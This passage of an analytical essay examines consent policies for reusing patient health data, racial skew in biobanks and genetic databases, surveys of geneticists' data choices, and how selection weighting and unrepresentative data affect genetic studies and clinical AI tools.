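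Other surveys suggest that people value control more than information. Hagen's *Survey* reports on an experiment in which 3,539 US adults weighed protections for their digital health data. Consent mattered most, followed by the ability to delete data and regulatory oversight, and transparency mattered least of the four. In Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey*, almost 80 percent of patients wanted to be able to opt out of sharing health data with companies. All five policies in the 2014 survey let people decide whether to donate, so the 43.6 percent who rejected blanket consent rejected a policy that offers more choice than notice alone.

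An opt-out would meet much of this objection while still including everyone who does nothing. The citizens' jury in *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* chose this approach for research on patients' treatment data, on condition that patients were properly informed. Jurors most wanted a health professional to explain it in person, and fewer than half supported using QR codes. However, groups might opt out at different rates, which would bring back some of the skew that using everyone's records avoids. Because opting out takes effort, the skew might be smaller than under a system that requires a signature, but researchers would need to measure it.

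Better forms may also miss part of the problem, because notice is one-way by design. The patient experts interviewed for *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* supported reuse of medical data but attached conditions to it. The researchers concluded that patients lacked two-way communication with those involved more than they lacked information in the narrow sense.

### Could notice drive some people away?

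The 2023 commentary leaves open whether patients who learn about commercial use will trust the hospital less, change how they use its care, or become further marginalized. The Michigan survey offers a first test. Respondents saw either a poster from the hospital or a mock news article, both saying that Michigan Medicine uses patients' information and specimens for research. On a five-point scale, trust fell by 0.08 points, comfort fell by 0.07, and concern about privacy rose by 0.16. Respondents also rated the hospital as slightly more transparent. The poster and the article had about the same effect, but 94.6 percent said they would rather learn about the research use from the hospital.

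These changes are very small, and some may come from answering the same questions twice, since every respondent saw one of the two messages. Neither message mentioned companies or sales, the things patients object to most. The result is therefore reassuring about a mild notice, but it is much weaker evidence about the commercial disclosure that Spector-Bagdady thinks hospitals owe.

The survey is also weak evidence about the groups Spector-Bagdady worries about. The respondents were fluent in English and included only 42 Black and 39 Asian patients. If Black respondents' answers varied as much as everyone else's, their average trust would have had to fall by about 0.2 points, more than twice the overall drop, to be distinguishable from chance. And because the respondents had signed up on a website for research volunteers, the survey would have missed a larger loss of trust among people who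 already avoid research.

Before seeing either message, 16.7 percent of respondents said they had withheld health information from a clinician over privacy concerns, and 8.3 percent had avoided seeking care. If notice made these concerns more common in one group, the hospital's records would become less complete for patients in that group, and they might get worse treatment.

More openness could also attract people. *Decentralized Biobanking Pathway to Precision Medicine* describes a pilot that let biobank members follow what happened to their specimens. Nearly 10 percent signed up within two months, and enrollment in the biobank was 65 percent higher than in the same period a year earlier. There was no comparison group, so something other than the tracking may have caused the increase.

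### A duty to take part, and who gains from it

Some bioethicists question the demand for consent. Ruth Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that patients can have a moral obligation to contribute to low-risk research that improves care, because they benefit from a health system that learns from its patients. Spector-Bagdady agrees, but other ethicists do not, and she has cited a study in which most people did not believe they had any ethical obligation to take part in health research. Yet 72.3 percent of the Michigan respondents agreed that patients should share their health information for low-risk research. People may accept that they should share their information but not that a hospital may share it without their consent.

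The obligation is also weakest where researchers most want to rely on it. If patients owe their data because earlier research improved their care, people whom that research neglected, or who have trouble getting care, owe less. The argument also does not easily extend to a company that keeps the profits.

Defenders of informed refusal also argue that a high rate of refusal in one community is a judgment researchers should answer, and that getting the data another way avoids doing so. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues cite one of them, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, whose 2016 article *Informed Refusal* treats the ability to say no as part of justice. If the proportion of Michigan patients unwilling to share their records matched the proportion who did not join the biobank, using everyone's records would go against the wishes of nearly half of Black patients and about a quarter of White patients.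 The true numbers are probably lower, because some patients may never have been approached and giving blood is a bigger request than sharing a record. But objections would still be most common among the patients the policy is supposed to help include.

Her best reply is that leaving people out also harms them, including those who would gladly have taken part. One person's refusal can make a dataset less useful for others in the same group, who had no say in it. This is a serious argument for including everyone in low-risk studies. But using people's data without asking, in the name of justice toward them, is defensible only if the research produces tools that work better for them and that they can get.

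## Studies of researchers, and the effect of skewed data on genetic and AI tools

Recruiting a wider range of people does little for them unless researchers use their data. To learn how researchers choose which data to use, Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues interviewed 23 American academic geneticists by phone or video between March and July 2020 (*A Double-Edged Sword*, 2024). The team found them through recent papers, made sure that about half had used data from a private company such as 23andMe, and made a point of inviting women and Latino, Black and Asian researchers.

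None of the 23 researchers interviewed mentioned demographic diversity when asked how they had picked a database, though almost all agreed that it was important when the interviewers pressed them. They talked about size, ease of access, and not having to collect data themselves, a task one called "one of the most horrific experiences known to man" (Spector-Bagdady 2025, *The Genetic Data Market*). Only three could say what the people in their data had consented to, and they knew because a journal had made them disclose it. But one interviewee said that narrow consent had ruled out many datasets.

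The team then surveyed 294 US academic geneticists in the second half of 2022. *Genetic Researchers' Use of and Interest in Research With Diverse Ancestral Groups* (Jaffe, Greene and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88.8 percent had used data from people of European ancestry, significantly more than had used data from any other group. Most respondents considered only the European samples they had worked with adequate for their research. For those samples, 90.6 percent rated databases held by research consortia as adequate, compared with 89.7 percent for government databases and 80.8 percent for private ones. Yet 211 of the 294 were interested in working with at least one ancestral group they had not studied before.

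Spector-Bagdady thinks the two studies differ because of how the team asked the question. In this view, researchers say yes when asked directly whether they want diverse data, but when asked what they look for in a database, they name features they can realistically get, which don't include diversity. But it is also easy to agree that diversity matters, particularly when bioethicists are asking. Respondents were less interested in data from some specific groups. Of the 210 who had never used data from Indigenous populations, 121 (58 percent) wanted to. A better test would offer researchers two databases that match in size, quality and ease of access, but with one more diverse in ancestry. If availability is the obstacle, most should choose the more diverse one.

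### Problems with the survey's numbers

Jaffe and colleagues asked only the 211 respondents who had expressed interest what would make them more likely to study additional groups, but reported the answers as percentages of all 294 respondents. The last column below gives the answers as percentages of the 211.

| What would help | Respondents | Reported share (of 294) | Share of the 211 asked |
|---|---|---|---|
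| More diversity in existing databases | 201 | 68.4% | 95.3% |
| Better access to databases that are already diverse | 166 | 56.5% | 78.7% |
| More funding | 138 | 46.9% | 65.4% |
| More demographic data in the database | 113 | 38.4% | 53.6% |
| New research methods | 100 | 34.0% | 47.4% |
| More opportunities to publish | 39 | 13.3% | 18.5% |

The correction strengthens the main finding and means that most respondents chose funding and most chose demographic data. The last row shows that few respondents thought more chances to publish would change what they did. This is some evidence against Spector-Bagdady's argument that prestigious journals' preference for large datasets pushes researchers toward European data.

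More important to her argument, Jaffe and colleagues found no significant association between respondents' own race, gender or seniority and the diversity of the populations they had studied. Spector-Bagdady sees this as consistent with her view that the structure of academic medicine drives the choice of data more than personal preference does. She also warns that expecting researchers from excluded groups to fix the problem would burden them further.

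Only four of the survey's respondents were Black, and none were Indigenous. If all four Black respondents had used African-ancestry data and half of the other respondents had, the difference would still miss the usual one-in-20 threshold for significance, because four people drawn at random from an evenly split group would all have used it one time in 16. The survey could support some conclusions about the 70 Asian and 179 White respondents, but almost none about whether training more Black geneticists would lead to more research on Black patients. The comparison between types of database has a milder version of this problem, because only 52 people rated the European samples in private databases.

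The response rate was also low. The team's emails reached 1,911 researchers, and 273 of them completed the survey. Another 21 respondents came through a professional society. The invitation did not mention diversity, so at least it did not directly attract people who cared about that subject.

### A collective problem

In *The Genetic Data Market*, Spector-Bagdady argues that researchers use the data that are available, so individual researchers cannot solve the problem of skewed data by choosing better data. Recruiting a diverse group from scratch takes years and money that a grant or a promotion schedule may not allow, while a geneticist who uses an existing database is limited to the people already in it. She adds that researchers who find something new in a non-European population may struggle to convince others, because the field treats European results as the baseline.

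A separate analysis of Alzheimer's genetics fits this account. *European Skew in Genetic Research Databases Won’t Abate Without More Concerted Effort* (Field, Orlando and Rosoff, 2023) reviewed more than 150 studies published between 1997 and 2022. Weighted by sample size, 84 percent of the genomes were European, and this had changed little over the period. Studies of mostly non-European people tended to be very small. Some journals had published only all-European studies while others regularly published diverse ones, so Field and colleagues suggest that editors consider diversity when they review papers. The difference between journals might instead reflect where their authors work.

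All of Us, the federal biobank, is the most direct attempt to change what data are available to researchers. Spector-Bagdady praises it but points out that it is separate from the larger databases they already use. To combine the data, researchers must make the records comparable and reconcile different consent terms. All of Us has unusually thorough consent and community oversight, which probably helped it recruit a diverse group but now makes its data harder to merge. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that adding diverse participants to widely used databases might do more than building separate ones. Their respondents answered from past experience, so the survey cannot show whether later releases from All of Us have changed researchers' habits.

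Spector-Bagdady writes that the Trump administration has redirected funding away from health equity, and that its executive order on "woke AI" prohibits agencies from assessing AI models for biases such as racism and sexism. She therefore argues that universities should act together and offer companies their expertise only on terms that support research for excluded communities. As a precedent, she cites several universities that banned drug sales representatives from campus in the early 2000s, after which their doctors prescribed fewer of the drugs those representatives had promoted.

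The precedent only partly fits, because universities could ban salespeople by themselves but cannot obtain diverse data from a company that has never collected them. Spector-Bagdady also concedes that universities are losing bargaining power as federal money shrinks. Lenarczyk, Smith and Price (2025), in *The European Health Data Space as a Compass for Academic/Industry Collaborations*, call her proposal timely but are wary of expecting too much from industry. Another reply, Labrecque, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *When 'More Isn't More'*, argues for better genetic data infrastructure, which is closer to the obstacle she describes with All of Us.

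*Differences Between Government, Consortium, and Private Database Stewards* (2026), a further analysis of the 294 responses, reports that researchers generally have a choice of database, which lets them put data quality first. Their biggest complaint about government data was that it was incomplete. Researchers could therefore pass over a diverse database, even one that is easy to obtain, if it lacks the clinical detail they need.

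### From a skewed biobank to a worse tool

Jenna Wiens, the computer scientist who led the 2021 enrollment study with Spector-Bagdady, warned that without data that generalize "we risk building tools that perpetuate disparities in care and outcomes", according to Gavin. The study did not train or test an AI model, so her warning was an inference. It is plausible, but the risk depends on more than the makeup of the data. If a blood test predicts kidney failure in the same way for everyone, a model trained mostly on White patients may work well for Asian patients too. It will do worse if the relationship differs between groups and the data contain too few Asian patients to reveal the difference.

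Genetics is a clear example of the second kind. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares many people's genomes to find variants linked to a disease or trait. Often the variant it finds does not cause the disease but is usually inherited with one that does. How reliably the two are inherited together varies between populations, so a variant that is a good marker in Europeans may be a poor one elsewhere. This is one reason polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many variants to estimate a person's risk, generally predict less well in populations unlike those that supplied the data.

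Spector-Bagdady cites a major catalog of these studies in which 78 percent of participants are of European ancestry, 9 percent East Asian and 2.4 percent African. The participants of African ancestry contributed to 7 percent of the catalog's associations, about three times their share of participants, because populations of African ancestry are more genetically varied. Leaving them out therefore deprives everyone of some discoveries. But the imbalance is worldwide, and a few percentage points of enrollment at one Michigan hospital can hardly affect it. The consent gap matters for genetic tools mainly if many biobanks have similar gaps.

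### Why matching the population may not be enough

Suppose a disease affects 2 percent of people in every group. The first row of the table applies that rate to the patients who had enrolled in MGI by the time of the 2021 study. The second keeps the biobank the same size but gives it the racial makeup of the hospital's patients. The other rows use counts from *To weight or not to weight?* (Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed the health records of three biobanks.

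| Database | White cases | Black cases | Asian cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGI, 2021 study | 1,214 | 69 | 20 |
| MGI, if it matched the hospital's patients | 945 | 99 | 64 |
| MGI, August 2022 | 1,351 | 99 | 60 |
| All of Us | 2,703 | 905 | 131 |
| UK Biobank | 7,556 | 128 | 178 |

Suppose 20 percent of healthy people and 26 percent of people with the disease carry a particular variant. With 20 cases, the margin of error around the 26 percent is about 19 percentage points. With 64 cases it is about 11 points, which is far too wide to distinguish 26 from 20. With 1,214 cases it is 2.5 points, but even then the result would fall just short of the usual threshold for genome-wide studies, which is very strict because they test so many variants at once. A perfectly representative MGI still could not study this disease in its Asian patients.

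Databases described as "diverse" can still have too few people from particular groups. All of Us makes a large difference for Black patients but a smaller one for Asian patients, who made up 2.7 percent of the participants that Salvatore and colleagues analyzed, compared with 5.9 percent of US adults.

The August 2022 counts also break down MGI participants by race, which other recent descriptions of the biobank do not. Asian people were 3.7 percent of participants, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2021 study, and Black people were 6.1 percent, compared with 5.1 percent. The newer figures include people MGI recruited through diabetes and mental health clinics and a study of wearable devices, which may explain part of the increase. The two papers may also have classified race differently.

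### What weighting can fix

Researchers can adjust for skewed enrollment in a biobank by giving more weight to participants who resemble the people who did not enroll. They estimate each participant's probability of enrolling, p, and in one common version set the selection weight to (1 − p)/p. Someone with an 80 percent chance of enrolling gets a weight of 0.25, and someone with a 20 percent chance gets a weight of 4.

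Weighting cannot add the missing cases. Giving each of MGI's 20 Asian cases a weight of about three makes them count as 64, but the margin of error among them stays at 19 points because the data still come from only 20 people. Weighting also magnifies the effect of any unusual case among them.

Salvatore and colleagues weighted MGI and All of Us to resemble US adults, and UK Biobank to resemble the people eligible for it. Weighting greatly changed estimates of how common diseases are, especially in MGI, where the typical estimate fell by 39 percent because a hospital biobank includes many sick people. In a search for conditions associated with colorectal cancer, the strongest associations mostly remained after weighting, but weaker ones gained or lost significance. In MGI, nine associations were significant before weighting and 26 after, and only three were significant both times.

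Salvatore and colleagues also checked one estimate against cancer registries, which show that women have roughly 24 to 34 percent lower odds of colorectal cancer than men. In unweighted MGI data the difference was 15 percent, and two weighting methods raised it to 20 and 29 percent. The unweighted UK Biobank estimate was already within the registry range. In All of Us, the main weighting method lowered the estimate from 9 to 5 percent, further from that range. They think this happened because the difference between the sexes varies strongly by race in All of Us, and they recommend analyzing groups separately when the data allow it.

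The weights also did not fully reproduce the target population. They raised the Asian share of MGI from 3.7 to 11.4 percent, well above the national figure of 5.9 percent, while the Hispanic share reached only 6.4 percent against a target of 16.5 percent.

### The 54 percent result

*Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* (Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting increased the number of known links between variants and diseases that replicated in ATLAS, a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, by 54 percent. The researchers compared the biobank's 104,516 participants with about 1.5 million other patients. Having a primary care doctor at UCLA was the strongest predictor of enrollment (70 percent of participants had one, against 22 percent of the others). The researchers calculated weights from this, age, frequency of visits and two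 measures of neighborhood disadvantage, then tested 1,879 known links in the 48,664 participants with usable genetic and clinical data.

The 2025 preprint of *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* gives the counts behind the 54 percent figure. The weighted and unweighted analyses replicated 389 links in common. The unweighted analysis alone replicated another 217, and the weighted analysis alone another 335. The 54 percent is the increase from 217 to 335, which leaves out the links that both analyses replicated. With those included, weighting raised the total from 606 to 724, or 19.5 percent. The gain was proportionally larger under a much stricter test of significance, from 94 to 175.

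Weighting also raised the number of significant links that contradicted the earlier research from 3 to 114. In these, a variant known to raise risk seemed to lower it, or the reverse. The weighted analysis gained 118 confirmations and 111 contradictions in total. Pimplaskar and colleagues attribute some of the contradictions to differences between ancestries, since people of non-European ancestry tended to receive larger weights. About 78 percent of the known links came from studies of Europeans, so a result that disagrees with them is not necessarily an error. But an analysis that understated the uncertainty of weighted estimates would also produce extra significant results in both directions.

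Some of that uncertainty comes from very unequal weights, which let a few people dominate the results. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures the loss of precision. In ATLAS, weighting reduced the effective sample size from 48,664 to about 11,320. Pimplaskar and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for rare variants, where even the full sample may contain few carriers.

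The researchers also tested polygenic scores for five traits. Weighting barely changed the association between a score and its own condition, such as the depression score and diagnosed depression. It changed associations with other conditions more, and for a score meant to capture happiness with one's health, most of the associations disappeared. Skewed enrollment within one biobank therefore seems to have made little difference to the most obvious use of these scores. The researchers did not compare how accurately the scores predicted disease in each ancestry group, which a patient would need to know.

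### Clinical AI

Neither weighting study built a clinical AI tool, and the consent gap may matter less for such tools than the 2021 warning implies. Many are trained on ordinary health records, so a biobank's skew directly affects only those that need DNA or other data that come with enrollment.

Spector-Bagdady cites a 2020 finding that more than 70 percent of the medical algorithms studied were trained on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. She also cites a review of 28,000 articles used to develop medical AI, in which fewer than 10 percent reported participants' race or ethnicity. Without that information, developers cannot check whether a tool makes more mistakes for one group than for another.

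Researchers could test the warning directly by training the same model several times on datasets of equal size but different makeup, then counting missed diagnoses and false alarms in each group. They would also need a reliable record of who was really ill, because doctors may miss more cases in one group even when both are equally represented in the data. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors have diagnosed 90 of them in group A but only 60 in group B. A model that learned to predict the diagnoses perfectly would miss 10 people in group A and 40 in group B. Adding more patients from group B would not correct this if they had been diagnosed at the same rate.
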